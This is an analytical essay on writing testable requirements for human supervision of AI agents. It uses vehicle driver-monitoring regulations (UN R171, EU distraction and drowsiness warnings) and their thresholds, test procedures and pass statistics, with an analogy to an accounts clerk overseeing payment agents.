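# Writing testable requirements for human supervision of AI agents: what driver-attention rules teach

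## Background: what makes a supervision requirement testable

Many new cars can steer and hold their speed for long stretches while a person sits behind the wheel and watches. That person is still legally the driver and has to step in when the car makes a mistake. Some office workers are now in a similar position with AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human input by taking actions such as running code or making payments. Both the driver and the office worker are supervisors, meaning people who watch an automated system and correct its errors. Regulators want supervisors to pay attention, but this is hard to write into a rule because nobody can see attention.

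Vehicle regulators have tried two ways of writing a supervision requirement, and *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) contains both. It comes from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), under which governments agree common technical rules for vehicles. The regulation covers Driver Control Assistance Systems (DCAS), which steer and control speed while the driver stays responsible. One paragraph requires a system "designed to ensure the driver remains engaged with the driving task". Another requires that, above 10 km/h, the car tell the driver to look back at the road no later than five seconds after they look away. Engineers could disagree at length about whether a car meets the first requirement, but they could check the second in an afternoon with a test driver and a stopwatch.

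The precise wording also changes who has to comply. "The driver shall stay attentive" applies to the driver, while the five-second rule applies to the manufacturer. UNECE notes that the regulation is not meant to set requirements for drivers. A laboratory can check a manufacturer's compliance by testing a type of car before it goes on sale, but it cannot test every future buyer.

### The parts of a testable requirement

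A rule that a test body can apply has seven parts. The right-hand column fills them in for the five-second rule.

| Part | What it settles | In the five-second rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scope | Which products, in which conditions | Passenger and goods vehicles with a DCAS, above 10 km/h |
| Proxy | The measurable thing that stands in for the one nobody can measure | Eyes or head turned away from the areas that matter for driving |
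| Threshold | The value at which something has to happen | Five seconds |
| Test procedure | How testers create the situation and measure the response | Physical tests on a track and on public roads, plus an audit of the maker's documents |
| Acceptance criterion | The result the system must reach to pass | The warning comes in time in every relevant test |
| Consequence of failure | What the maker stands to lose | The authority refuses approval, or later withdraws it |
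| Checks after approval | How anyone finds out that the product stays safe | Checks on production, and in-service monitoring: the maker collects and reports safety data from the road |

The proxy is the part most open to criticism. UNECE concedes in the regulation's introduction that monitoring systems detect physical signs of disengagement and cannot at present assess cognitive disengagement directly. A driver can face the road while thinking about something else. The regulation defines driver disengagement as "the system's determination of the driver's current inability" to perceive, plan or decide safely and to intervene. On that wording, a driver whose lapse the system misses has not disengaged. The definition gives testers something they can work with, but it also lets the measurement replace the driver's actual engagement, which is what people cared about in the first place.

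UNECE uses three phrases to show how an assessor should check each provision. "The system shall" means the system must always deliver the result, including in all relevant tests. "Shall aim to" allows for circumstances in which the result can't be achieved. "Shall be designed to" marks requirements that are hard to verify from performance, so assessors examine the design instead, including its control strategies. The broad duty to keep the driver engaged uses this third phrase and refers to the paragraphs that contain the numbers. A rule-writer can therefore keep a broad duty in the text, provided the text also makes clear what evidence will count.

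### Who does the checking

The UN and EU systems are based on type approval, in which a public authority certifies before sale that a type of vehicle meets the technical requirements. *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018) defines the roles in the EU system. The manufacturer is responsible for every aspect of the approval and for ensuring that later production conforms to it, even where other firms did part of the design or construction. The approval authority is a national body that issues, refuses and withdraws certificates. It also designates the technical services, which are the laboratories and assessment bodies that carry out the tests and inspections.

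To get a DCAS approved, the manufacturer asks the authority of a country that applies the regulation. It submits documents on the system's basic design and its links to the rest of the vehicle, along with a representative vehicle for testing. The authority also checks that the manufacturer has arrangements to keep production consistent. If the type meets the requirements, the authority must grant approval. It then assigns an approval number and notifies the other countries that apply the regulation. Every vehicle of the type carries a mark, a letter E in a circle with the number of the approving country. In the EU, the manufacturer also issues a certificate of conformity stating that a particular vehicle matches the approved type.

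Checks used to rely heavily on prototypes. VDA, the German car industry's association, says the 2018 regulation added regular spot checks by member states on vehicles already on the market. The European Commission can fine manufacturers and importers up to €30,000 for each non-compliant vehicle, according to the European Parliament's summary of the law. The law also provides for penalties on technical services that falsify test results.

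In the United States, by contrast, NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, does not approve or certify vehicles. It issues safety standards, manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet them, and the agency tests vehicles from time to time. The test conditions and procedures in the standards therefore apply to the agency's own compliance testing, as NHTSA (2020) restated, and a manufacturer can certify a vehicle without designing it so that the agency can run the test on it. The system relies heavily on what manufacturers must do after sale. NHTSA's *Requirements for Manufacturers of Motor Vehicles and Motor Vehicle Equipment* (2026) lists duties to report non-compliance and safety defects to the agency, to notify owners and dealers, and to provide a remedy.

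A regulator can apply the same threshold and test before sale, through type approval, or after it, by enforcing the maker's self-certification. A rule for AI agents could take either route. Type approval gives more assurance on the first day. Self-certification is quicker, which matters for software that changes often, but it relies on a regulator with enough staff to check compliance. A bare duty of attentiveness suits neither route, because it is too vague for an authority to certify or for anyone to check a maker's claim to have met it.

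### Three kinds of rule

The legal scholar Cary Coglianese classifies rules by whether they command an action (means) or a result (ends), and by whether they target a particular cause of a problem (micro) or the whole problem (macro). Three of the four resulting kinds matter for supervision.

A design-based rule prescribes the means a firm must use. Coglianese's example is an order to install a hazard warning sign in a certain colour scheme. An inspector can check compliance at a glance, but the rule is rigid, because the firm has to put up the sign even where something else would work better.

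Performance-based rules set a result that must be shown in a test and leave the design to the maker, as a limit on factory chimney emissions does. The five-second rule is mostly performance-based, since a manufacturer may choose its own camera and software, but it also dictates that the response to a long look away must be a certain kind of warning. Such a mix is normal. Design and performance standards are "end points along a spectrum", as Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead argued in 2003 (quoted by the Mercatus Center, an American research institute). The five-second rule fixes the performance of the warning system. A rule nearer the performance end would fix the performance of driver and car together, for instance the share of hazards that drivers notice in time while the system is steering. Such a rule would come closer to what regulators want, but it would be much harder to test, because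 people vary more than cameras do.

Management-based rules require a firm to analyse its own risks, write a plan to control them and follow that plan. In food safety, the standard example, processors have to work out where contamination could enter their own production and set controls at those points. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, named the approach and noted several older names for it, including "enforced self-regulation". The approach suits problems where firms differ widely and results are hard to measure, but a firm may write an excellent plan without changing how it operates.

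The remaining category in Coglianese's grid is the general duty to avoid harm, which is enforced through liability after an accident. "The driver shall stay attentive" works in much the same way, because nobody examines the driver's attention until there has been a crash. UNECE's regulation mixes types of rule. Besides requiring timed warnings, it obliges manufacturers to devise their own strategies against overreliance and defend them to the authority, which is effectively management-based regulation.

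### The person who watches

Supervision rules are needed only where a human has to supervise. In vehicle law, those cases are defined by the levels of driving automation set by the standards body SAE International. A DCAS is level 2, or partial automation. It steers and controls speed, while the driver does the rest of the driving and supervises the system throughout. At levels 3 to 5, the vehicle has an automated driving system that can manage every situation one can reasonably expect in the conditions its maker designed it for. According to UNECE, the driver may disengage from the driving task only at these levels. An AI agent is like a level 2 car, however capable it is, if a human reviewer remains responsible for its every mistake.

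UNECE warns that the better the system, the more drivers will trust it and the less closely they will supervise it over time. Psychologists distinguish two ways this kind of work goes wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough checking. Vigilance decrement is the tendency to miss more rare signals the longer one watches for them. The two call for different proxies. A camera that tracks the eyes may catch a supervisor whose attention has drifted, but it will not catch one who reads every line on the screen and agrees with all of it.

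In AI law, the supervision of an AI system by people is called human oversight, the term used in the EU's AI Act. The amount of work an agent does between human checks has grown quickly. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures it by the time horizon, which is the length of task an agent can complete with a given reliability, expressed as the time a human expert would need. In March 2025 the horizon at 50% reliability was about an hour. Public models have improved rapidly since then, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR report of November 2026, that the models' capabilities are getting harder to measure.

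A 50% horizon means that the agent fails half the time on tasks of that length, so a supervisor still has many failures to catch. Agents' performance on office work outside such test sets also remains uneven. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models, including the leading ones from Anthropic and OpenAI, on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

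Suppose a wholesaler receives 600 supplier invoices a day. AI agents read each invoice, match it to the purchase order and delivery note, look up the supplier's bank details and prepare the payment. An accounts clerk supervises the agents and can approve, hold or reject any payment, or stop the agents. In a seven-hour day, the clerk has an average of 42 seconds per invoice. Suppose also that one prepared payment in 200 is wrong, because a supplier has billed twice, the goods never came, or an agent has accepted new bank details from a fraudster. The clerk then has to find three errors among the day's 600 payments.

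The firm's policy might say that "the clerk shall exercise effective oversight of the agents." The firm could easily add some of what is missing, such as limiting the scope to payments above a certain sum and saying what happens when the clerk does not respond. It is harder to find a measurable proxy for oversight. Software can record that the clerk opened an invoice and kept it on the screen for 42 seconds, but that is very little evidence of whether the clerk compared the bank details with the supplier's file.

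The clerk usually has more time to decide than the driver, because a doubtful payment can wait until the next day. But the clerk has less independent information, because the driver can see the road regardless of what the car's sensors detect, while the clerk sees mainly what the agents have put on the screen.

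## What the driver rules measure, and how long a driver may look away

Rule-writers have to pick a physical sign that a driver is watching the road, and regulators first chose hands on the wheel. Before the DCAS regulation, assisted steering in Europe came under UN Regulation No. 79, on steering equipment, which required a car to check only whether the driver was holding the wheel. *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving* (Mütze, 2024), written for the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety campaign group, describes the timing. The car must show a warning within 15 seconds of the driver letting go. By 30 seconds, the warning must turn red and a sound must start. After another 30 seconds without hands on the wheel, the system switches itself off.

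That makes one minute in total, during which a car at 120 km/h travels two kilometres. The last step, switching off the system, leaves the driver to steer, even though someone who has ignored 45 seconds of warnings may well be asleep or ill.

The check is also easy to cheat. According to Mütze, a weight on the steering wheel satisfies it in some cars. Even without cheating, a driver can rest one hand on the wheel and read a phone in the other. Hand position is decent evidence of how quickly a driver could steer, but not of whether they have seen the lorry ahead. After a two-year investigation that included several real crashes, the Dutch Safety Board concluded in 2019 that the regulation did too little to keep drivers attentive. A firm that checked on its invoice clerk by counting mouse clicks would have the same problems, because a simple script can generate clicks and a clerk can click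 without reading.

### Looking down: the EU's distraction warning

The EU's Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) tracks the driver's eyes instead. EU law requires it in new cars, vans, lorries and buses, whether or not they have assisted steering. The European Commission estimates that distracted road users cause 10% to 30% of crashes in Europe.

The technical requirements are in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2023). They start with a general duty to detect when the driver's visual attention is not on the driving task, and then turn that duty into geometry. All angles run from a single design point, 635 mm above a reference point in the driver's seat, which stands for the driver's eyes. Seen from there, the cabin has three areas:

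- Area 1 is the roof, plus everything in the vehicle more than 55° to the left or right of straight ahead.
- Area 2 is the windscreen and windows, with a margin of 10° around them.
- Area 3 is everything below a plane that slopes down from the eye point at 30°, apart from what already belongs to Area 1 or Area 2.

Only a gaze into Area 3 starts the timer, though a manufacturer may add parts of Areas 1 and 2 to that area. The 30° plane puts an object 80 cm in front of the driver's eyes in Area 3 only if it is more than about 46 cm below them. The driver's lap and knees are inside the area. A phone in a windscreen holder is outside it, and so is a child on the back seat, however long the driver turns round to look.

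At 50 km/h or more, the car must warn drivers once they have looked into Area 3 for 3.5 seconds. Between 20 and 50 km/h, the limit is six seconds. The warning may come up to 1.5 seconds later in what the annexes call non-nominal situations, where something about the driver, the car or the surroundings interferes with the system but stays within limits the manufacturer has declared.

The count runs at any speed while the system is on, so a driver who has been looking down for four seconds at 45 km/h gets a warning as soon as the car reaches 50. A brief eye movement out of Area 3 and back does not reset the count. The manufacturer sets the maximum length of such a movement, which must be at least 50 milliseconds.

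The warning consists of a visual signal plus a sound or a vibration, and it may grow stronger until the driver looks up. No further step, such as slowing the car, follows the warning. The driver can turn off the warnings or the whole system until the next start.

The annexes also allow the system to use images of the driver but forbid it to identify the person. It may continuously record and keep only the data it needs to function, within a closed loop. These limits are easy to accept in a car, where only the driver receives the warning, but an employer who used a similar camera to monitor the invoice clerk would probably want to see the results.

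### The two-second finding

Critics of these limits favor two seconds instead. The figure comes from a naturalistic driving study, published by Klauer and colleagues in 2006, that recorded people on their everyday journeys. According to Mütze, the study found that looking away from the road for more than two seconds, for any purpose, at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash compared with normal driving. He considers two seconds the longest safe look away and would like it to be the legal limit for DCAS.

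The study supports a slightly weaker claim. Risk doubled when drivers looked away for more than two seconds, but that does not mean a look of 1.9 seconds is safe. Regulators also cannot decide from this result alone how early a warning should come, because warnings have drawbacks too.

Much of the European Commission's *Report on Advanced Driver Distraction Warning systems*, which the research firm TRL prepared as groundwork for the rule, is about those drawbacks. TRL reviewed the literature and consulted six suppliers, seven carmakers and Euro NCAP, the body that gives new cars their safety ratings. Only one of the carmakers had a system on the market at the time. The problem for the carmakers was false alarms, because drivers look at mirrors, road signs, side windows and instruments in order to drive, and a camera cannot easily tell such a look from an idle one. A driver who gets too many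 pointless warnings will ignore them or turn the system off, and the warnings themselves can distract.

The report also argues that the two-second figure has a narrow origin. It comes from drivers using a phone or in-car device, who are generally looking down and whose minds and hands are also busy. Someone who looks sideways can often still see the road from the corner of the eye, because human vision spans 200° or more from left to right. It extends only about 60° upwards, so a driver who looks down loses sight of the road sooner.

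This is a good reason for drawing Area 3 where it is, but it does little to justify allowing 3.5 seconds inside it, because Area 3 contains exactly the downward looks that the two-second figure is about. The longer limit therefore depends on the argument from false alarms, which is plausible because a two-second warning protects nobody once the driver has turned it off. But that argument is a prediction about drivers' behaviour, and only figures on how many of them turn the system off at each limit could settle it.

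Timers of this kind also miss the more common form of distraction. According to the Commission's report, distracted drivers more often glance back and forth between the road and the phone than stare at the phone. Another version of the threshold, which the report takes from the same 2006 study, would cover this by setting a limit of two seconds in total with the eyes off the road within a six-second window. But most of the systems that TRL heard about detected only single long glances, and the ADDW limits work the same way. A driver who repeatedly looks down for three seconds and up for one watches the road a quarter of the time and may never get a warning.

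### Slow cars and high screens

Mütze finds it senseless that ADDW allows a longer look between 20 and 50 km/h, the speeds at which cyclists and children are most likely to be about. On this point the criticism is right for most of the speeds at which people drive through towns. The limit drops from six seconds to 3.5 in a single step at 50 km/h, where a car may travel 49 metres before the warning. A car at 20 km/h may travel only 33 metres, but above about 30 km/h the six-second limit lets a car travel further than one at 50 km/h. At 49 km/h it may travel 82 metres, which is further than a car at 80 km/h may travel (78 metres).

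He is only partly right to complain that the EU system has to detect long looks at the lap or feet but not at the dashboard, where the touchscreen is and where many drivers mount their phones. The Commission's annexes do not exempt the dashboard as such, and the points that testers use for approval include the instrument cluster and the infotainment display, "when possible, within Area 3". The system therefore has to detect long looks at a screen low in the centre of the car, but a driver may watch a screen high up near the windscreen indefinitely. A manufacturer can widen this gap by moving the screen up, although a higher screen keeps more of the road in the driver's peripheral vision.

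The gap is likely to last. In March 2026 governments voted 35 to 0 to adopt UN Regulation No. 183 on advanced driver distraction warning (ADDW) systems. The regulation follows the EU rule, according to *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems*, an entry on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rule-making. The drafting group has put drowsiness warnings first, and GlobalAutoRegs' *DDADWS informal group status report to GRSG* gives mid-2027 as the earliest date for preparatory work on the next version of the distraction rule.

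### Hands and eyes together

A car with a DCAS must monitor the driver's hands and eyes. Under the UNECE regulation, drivers are motorically disengaged when they have taken their hands off the steering control, and visually disengaged when their gaze or head posture points away from every area relevant to the driving task at that moment. The system must at least monitor gaze, but it may use head posture instead when the camera cannot find the eyes or when head posture reveals the lapse sooner. The manufacturer lists the relevant areas, and the approval authority reviews the list.

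The regulation also makes the assistance depend on the monitoring. A DCAS may become active only if the driver is seated and belted and the system can monitor the driver for disengagement. If the camera loses track of the driver's eyes for a while, the system must not take the car out of its lane. A similar rule for AI agents would stop them from working whenever the software that checks on the supervisor was down.

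ETSC got the text to say that the dashboard and instrument panel never count as relevant areas. Mütze argued that because infotainment screens now show driving information as well as music and apps, a manufacturer might otherwise have listed the whole screen as relevant, and a driver could have browsed on it without a warning. The exclusion also makes sense because the instrument panel displays what the car's software has registered, and the driver must look at the road to catch what the software has missed. For the invoice clerk, the agents' summary of a payment is like the instrument panel and the supplier's file is like the road. A rule on this model would not count the time the clerk spends on the summary.

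The regulation also sets a minimum time that a driver must look at a relevant area to count as re-engaged. The required time depends on the situation but is never less than 200 milliseconds, which is hardly enough to take in a busy road. Under these time limits alone, a driver could spend an hour looking down for 4.8 seconds and up for 0.2 seconds at a time without triggering a request to look back.

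To prevent this, the manufacturer must have a strategy for repeated short looks away, such as requiring a longer look at the road or issuing a request immediately. These looks are the most common kind of visual distraction, but the provision that covers them is one of the vaguer ones. It sets no numerical requirements for the strategy, so an assessor has to judge it from the manufacturer's documents and demonstrations.

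### The longest permitted sequence

If the driver doesn't look back, the car must go through an escalation sequence, a series of increasingly strong warnings that ends with the system itself acting. Suppose a driver at 120 km/h looks down at a phone and keeps looking, and the manufacturer uses every second the regulation allows.

Five seconds after the driver looks down, when the car has travelled 167 metres, it issues an eyes-on request, normally a visual signal together with a sound or a vibration. Three seconds later the request has to become more intense. Within another five seconds the car issues a direct control alert, which tells the driver to take back the steering, or both the steering and the speed, immediately and without assistance. No later than ten seconds after the request first became more intense, the car has to begin a driver unavailability response, meaning that it brings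 itself to a safe stop. By that deadline, 18 seconds after the driver looked down, the car has travelled 600 metres without slowing down.

The sequence for hands is slower. The car must issue a hands-on request after five seconds, but it may wait up to five more as long as it can confirm that the driver is not visually disengaged. The request can be purely visual at first. The car must add a sound or a vibration within another ten seconds, and start the unavailability response within ten seconds of that. A driver who watches the road with folded arms can therefore go 30 seconds, or a kilometre at 120 km/h, before the car begins to stop. If the driver also looks away, the faster sequence for the eyes applies.

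The table gives the latest permitted times, with the distance that a car travels by then at 120 km/h.

| Step | Hands off, Regulation No. 79 | Hands off but eyes on the road, Regulation No. 171 | Eyes off the road, Regulation No. 171 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First warning | 15 s (500 m) | 10 s (333 m) | 5 s (167 m) |
| Stronger warning | 30 s (1,000 m) | 20 s (667 m) | 8 s (267 m) |
| Direct control alert | None | None | 13 s (433 m) |
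| Final action | 60 s (2,000 m): system switches off | 30 s (1,000 m): car begins to stop | 18 s (600 m): car begins to stop |

A manufacturer may escalate the warnings more quickly, start at a later stage, skip stages, give several warnings at once, or hold back one warning while another is active.

The biggest change from Regulation No. 79 is in the final action, which is now to stop the car rather than just switch off its steering assistance. A stopped car is a safe state, the condition a system goes to when its supervisor does not respond. It is not perfectly safe, especially on a motorway, but its safety no longer depends on the driver waking up.

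Drivers who keep ignoring the warnings temporarily lose the system. The manufacturer has to block it for the rest of the trip once prolonged inattention has led to more than one unavailability response, in which the car brings itself to a stop. This is lenient, because a driver can let the car stop itself twice before losing the system, and can then get it back by restarting the car.

### The case against five seconds

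Mütze objects mainly to the five seconds before the first eyes-on request. He says the drafters justified the number as a simplification of ADDW, which allows 3.5 seconds plus 1.5. He argues that the extra 1.5 seconds are for exceptional circumstances, and that drivers with a DCAS now always get them.

The legal text supports him. The extra time in ADDW compensates for conditions that interfere with the measurement, so it is unnecessary when the camera has a clear view of the driver's eyes. But the five-second DCAS limit is shorter than the six seconds ADDW allows below 50 km/h, and it applies above 10 km/h, whereas ADDW need not operate below 20 km/h. The simplification made the law stricter in towns and laxer on motorways. The DCAS limit also covers far more directions of gaze. If a driver keeps looking at a screen mounted high on the dashboard, the DCAS rule requires a request after five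 seconds, while the minimum requirements of ADDW do not require a warning.

In a car with both systems, the Commission's annexes allow ADDW to switch off automatically while an assistance system with its own suitable driver monitoring is active. On a motorway, a driver who looks down at their lap therefore gets a warning after 3.5 seconds when driving unaided, but possibly only after five when the DCAS is on. If the two limits have to differ, the shorter one should apply when the assistance is on, even though a look away arguably does less harm while the car is keeping its lane. A DCAS needs a driver because it cannot handle every situation, and Mütze cites several studies in which drivers with assistance were more inclined to do other things.

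### Hands off again

The 2024 text of the DCAS regulation left several paragraphs blank, marked "Reserved", for hands-off driving and for manoeuvres the car starts by itself. Two series of amendments have since allowed both. The 01 series permits these manoeuvres and lets a DCAS skip hands-on requests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024). The series became binding on 26 September 2025, after six months in which no country applying the regulation objected, as the United Nations (2025) announced.

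Under the original regulation, a car could propose a lane change but had to stay in its lane unless the driver confirmed it. In a system-initiated lane change, the car informs the driver, if possible at least three seconds ahead, and then changes lanes unless the driver intervenes. This makes an inattentive driver much more dangerous, because a bad lane change that would not have happened without the driver's confirmation now goes ahead if the driver isn't looking. An accounts office faces the same choice between holding payments until a clerk approves them and sending them unless a clerk stops them.

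GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) lists the 02 series as adding system-initiated manoeuvres on roads other than highways and when the car is not asking for hands on the wheel, as well as stronger driver monitoring. Governments adopted the series in June 2026, according to the secretariat's summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*.

Shortly before the vote, GlobalAutoRegs recorded changes that added the term "highway-like road" to the text. A draft definition in GlobalAutoRegs describes a road with at least two lanes, a speed limit of 80 km/h or more, a physical barrier between the two directions, and no junctions or crossings at the same level. Unlike a highway, it may be used by pedestrians and cyclists. Under an April 2026 proposal summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, cars approved under the 01 series would not have to ask drivers to put their hands on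 the wheel on such roads at speeds up to 130 km/h. The UN working party on automated vehicles sent an amended version to a vote in November 2026.

At the working party's meeting in January 2026, China's representative asked about the frequent amendments. China is writing its own national standard, and asked whether there was evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough and whether anyone had carried out evaluations or surveys before changing the rules. Norway asked something similar. The chair of the drafting task force answered that each series of amendments adds new uses and does not aim to correct safety deficiencies in the previous one.

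The answer does not settle China's question. The new series builds on the old one and adds uses, so the old one's safety record matters more, but there had been little time to collect data on it. The original regulation entered into force in September 2024, and governments adopted the 02 series 21 months later. The working party's chair said that the regulation ought to improve safety and invited all delegations to send data.

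Norway's representative welcomed the better driver monitoring in the amendments but also feared that hands-off driving and system-initiated manoeuvres might bring DCAS too close to automated driving systems, whose users may stop paying attention. Norway has had this worry for some time, and filed comments on a study of hands-off systems in October 2023. The FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, shares part of the worry. Its *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* warns that people can mistake advanced hands-free systems for self-driving ones.

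GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* (2026) records that in May 2026 Norway asked what safety benefit the concept of a highway-like road would bring, and China objected that the concept did not fit its classification of roads. The amendments went ahead despite these doubts. The original text forbids a manoeuvre from starting while the driver is disengaged, and a British proposal in GlobalAutoRegs would also require manufacturers to describe what the car does if the driver looks away partway through.

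### Where the mind is

Once a car no longer requires hands on the wheel, the direction of the driver's gaze is nearly all the evidence of attention that remains. Gaze does not reveal cognitive disengagement, which UNECE concedes monitoring systems cannot yet assess directly. The Commission's report distinguishes four types of distraction: manual (hands off the controls), visual (eyes off the road), auditory (noise that draws attention away) and cognitive (an occupied mind). A steering-wheel sensor checks the hands and a camera checks the eyes, but a driver in a heated argument over a speakerphone can pass both checks.

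The rules do little to address cognitive distraction. The ADDW annexes allow manufacturers to add warnings for it but do not require them. The DCAS regulation requires a strategy for drivers who have given no input over a prolonged period, and suggests checking whether they are drowsy, but it does not set the length of that period or the result the strategy must achieve. Shortening the time limits would not help, because they apply only to drivers who look away.

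## How the warning systems are tested, and what counts as a pass

Each of the EU's warning rules comes with a test. For the distraction warning (ADDW), the European Commission's annexes require the manufacturer to hand over a file that describes the system and its limits and reports how it did in repeated tests with human drivers. A technical service then spot-checks the system by having someone in the driver's seat look at their lap or the gear lever and timing the warning. The annexes set a pass mark for the spot-check but not for the manufacturer's own tests.

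### One driver and 14 places to look

One test driver is enough. By default, this person wears no glasses, hat or mask and has no facial hair apart from eyebrows, but the manufacturer may allow a test driver with glasses or a beard.

The driver looks at up to 14 places: each knee, the lap, the passenger's footwell and seat, the glove box, the air vents on either side, the instrument cluster, the buttons on the steering wheel, the gear lever, the heating controls, the infotainment display and the centre console. The manufacturer proposes the exact points. The driver has to look at each of them at least once at 20 to 35 km/h and once at 50 to 65 km/h, which makes 28 measurements in a car that has all 14, with none required at motorway speed.

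In a typical measurement, the car travels at 55 km/h and the driver watches the road until the system has classified them as undistracted for at least 15 seconds. The driver then looks at their left knee until the warning comes, or until at least three seconds after it was due. The legal limit at this speed is 3.5 seconds, and the annexes add half a second for measurement uncertainty. The system therefore has four seconds to respond, or 6.5 seconds at the lower speed.

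If the system misses a point, the testers repeat the measurement up to twice, and the driver has to do something different each time, such as reaching for an object instead of reading. A warning in either repeat is enough to pass that point. The car fails if the system misses even one point at the same speed on all three attempts.

According to the annexes, the repeats are meant to filter out imperfect human behaviour. This is fair, since a test driver may glance up for a moment or look at the wrong spot, and the manufacturer should not be penalised for it. But the repeats make the same allowance for the system's own lapses.

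### How often an unreliable system passes

Suppose a system misses each long look with probability *p*, independently of the others. It fails a measurement only if it misses three times, which has probability *p*³, so its chance of passing all 28 measurements is (1 − *p*³)²⁸. If *p* is 0.2, then *p*³ is 0.008, and 0.992 to the power of 28 is about 0.80. A system that misses one long look in five has an 80% chance of passing, and one that misses three in ten has a 46% chance.

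The test has to allow some repeats, because otherwise even a system that misses only one look in twenty would fail most of the time. But regulators could have set stricter conditions for them, as Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026) does when testers check whether a car brakes or steers earlier for an inattentive driver. A manufacturer whose car fails that check has to make a convincing case for a repeat, pay for two more runs, and pass both. The table applies that rule to the EU's 28 measurements, assuming that the manufacturer always gets its repeat.

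| Long looks the system misses | Chance of passing with no repeats | With the EU's repeats (one warning in two is enough) | With Euro NCAP's repeats (both must succeed) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 24% | Over 99% | 87% |
| 10% | 5% | 97% | 58% |
| 20% | 0.2% | 80% | 12% |
| 30% | Under 0.01% | 46% | 1% |

These figures also assume a single lighting condition. A system whose performance depends on daylight has to pass both by day and by night. If the testers measure every point in both conditions, the 80% falls to 64%.

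The assumption of independence matters more, because real misses cluster. For example, the rim of the steering wheel may hide the driver's eyes from the camera whenever the driver looks at one particular place. A system that misses 90% of looks at the gear lever and catches all others would miss about 6% of the looks in the test and fail the spot-check 93% of the time. If the same 6% of misses were spread evenly over all the points, the system would pass more than 99% of the time. So the spot-check is good at finding blind spots but poor at finding general unreliability.

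It is also poor at finding failures that depend on the driver. A camera that can't track the eyes of people who wear glasses can pass every measurement if the test driver doesn't wear them. The file is supposed to cover this, because in it the manufacturer must show that the system is effective for a representative part of the EU's drivers, but only within limits that the manufacturer itself declares. An accounts office would make the same mistake if it tested its checks on the invoice clerk using only neatly printed invoices from familiar suppliers.

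### Testing for sleepiness

EU law requires Driver Drowsiness and Attention Warning (DDAW) in vehicles that can go faster than 70 km/h. The system was hard to test because nobody can act drowsy on command in a way that a car will reliably recognise. It detects drowsiness mainly from the steering and the car's position in its lane. A sleepy driver makes fewer small steering corrections and more large, sudden ones, and wanders more from side to side.

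The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1341* (2021) concludes that neither a set of defined tests nor a machine that imitates a human driver could fully test a drowsiness warning system, because the system infers the driver's state indirectly. This is convincing, since a steering robot would show only whether the car recognises the drowsy steering programmed into the robot, and real drivers get sleepy in different ways. The regulation therefore requires the manufacturer to test the system on people and give the results to the technical service.

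The test needs at least ten participants, none of whom can have helped develop the system. They drive in a simulator or on a real road, where a safety backup, such as a second driver with a second set of pedals, must be ready to take over. About every five minutes, they rate themselves on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, which runs from 1, "extremely alert", to 9, "very sleepy, great effort to keep awake, fighting sleep". The five-minute interval is optional until a participant first reaches level 6. The system has to warn at level 8, "sleepy, some effort to keep awake", and may warn at level 7. The regulation recommends muting the warnings during the test so that they do not wake anyone.

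Self-rating is an odd measure because it relies on sleepy people to judge their own sleepiness, and a question every five minutes may keep them awake. Manufacturers may use another measure if they can show that it is equivalent. Examples include brain-wave recordings, the percentage of time the eyelids are closed, and ratings of video by at least three sleep experts working separately.

The scoring rules then turn ratings and warnings into successes and misses.

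| Successive ratings | Did the system warn? | How the test counts it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7, 8 | Yes | Success |
| 6, 7 | Yes | Success |
| 6, 7, 7 | No | Neither a success nor a miss |
| 7, 8, 8 | No | Miss |
| 7, 8, 7 | No | Outlier, not a miss |
| 7, 8, 6 | No | Excluded, because the ratings look unreliable |

A warning at a rating of 7 counts as a success, but silence at 7 doesn't count as a miss. Each rule makes sense alone, since the system is allowed but not required to warn at 7. Together they inflate the score. Suppose 20 people reach 7 but never 8, and the system warns ten of them. Those ten count as successes and the other ten drop out of the sample, so the manufacturer can report that the system detected 100% of cases. A test of how well the system detects level 8 would leave out warnings to people who never reached it.

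### Passing on the average

Each participant's sensitivity is the number of successes divided by the total number of successes and misses. The system passes if the average sensitivity over all participants is above 40%. On an open road, where testing is harder, 35% is enough.

Suppose ten participants each become drowsy several times, and the system warns five of them every time and the other five never. Its average sensitivity is 50%, so it passes, although half of the drivers have no working drowsiness warning. Software that monitored ten clerks in an accounts department could likewise be certified even if it never detected drowsiness in five of them.

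The regulation has a second way to pass, aimed at this problem. The lower bound of the 90% confidence interval for the sensitivity results must be above 20%, or above 17.5% on an open road. The European Commission interprets this to mean that 95% of participants have a sensitivity of more than 20%. A system that never warns half its drivers would fail under that reading. But an ordinary confidence interval describes how uncertain the average is, not how much individuals differ. Calculated that way for these ten people, the lower bound is about 23%, so the system would pass. Anyone who borrows this criterion for another field should decide which meaning they intend and write down the formula.

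The Commission prefers the second route because it would make systems work equally well for all drivers. It states this preference only in the recitals, which give the reasons for a regulation. The binding text lets a system pass by either route, so a manufacturer whose product works very unevenly can choose the route that uses the average.

Ten people is also a small sample. If each of them becomes drowsy once, a system that detects half of all drowsy spells will reach the required five out of ten only 62% of the time. One that detects 30% will reach five 15% of the time. The regulation does forbid the manufacturer to leave out participants who produced a success or a miss, unless the test went wrong or their ratings were unreliable, and the manufacturer must document those cases.

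The technical service has a small role. It checks the manufacturer's report and may ask for raw data, including data the manufacturer excluded. It also runs at least one test on the car, following the manufacturer's script, which should trigger a warning. The system passes if it gives one warning, and the testers may repeat a failed run up to twice.

### The missing limit on false alarms

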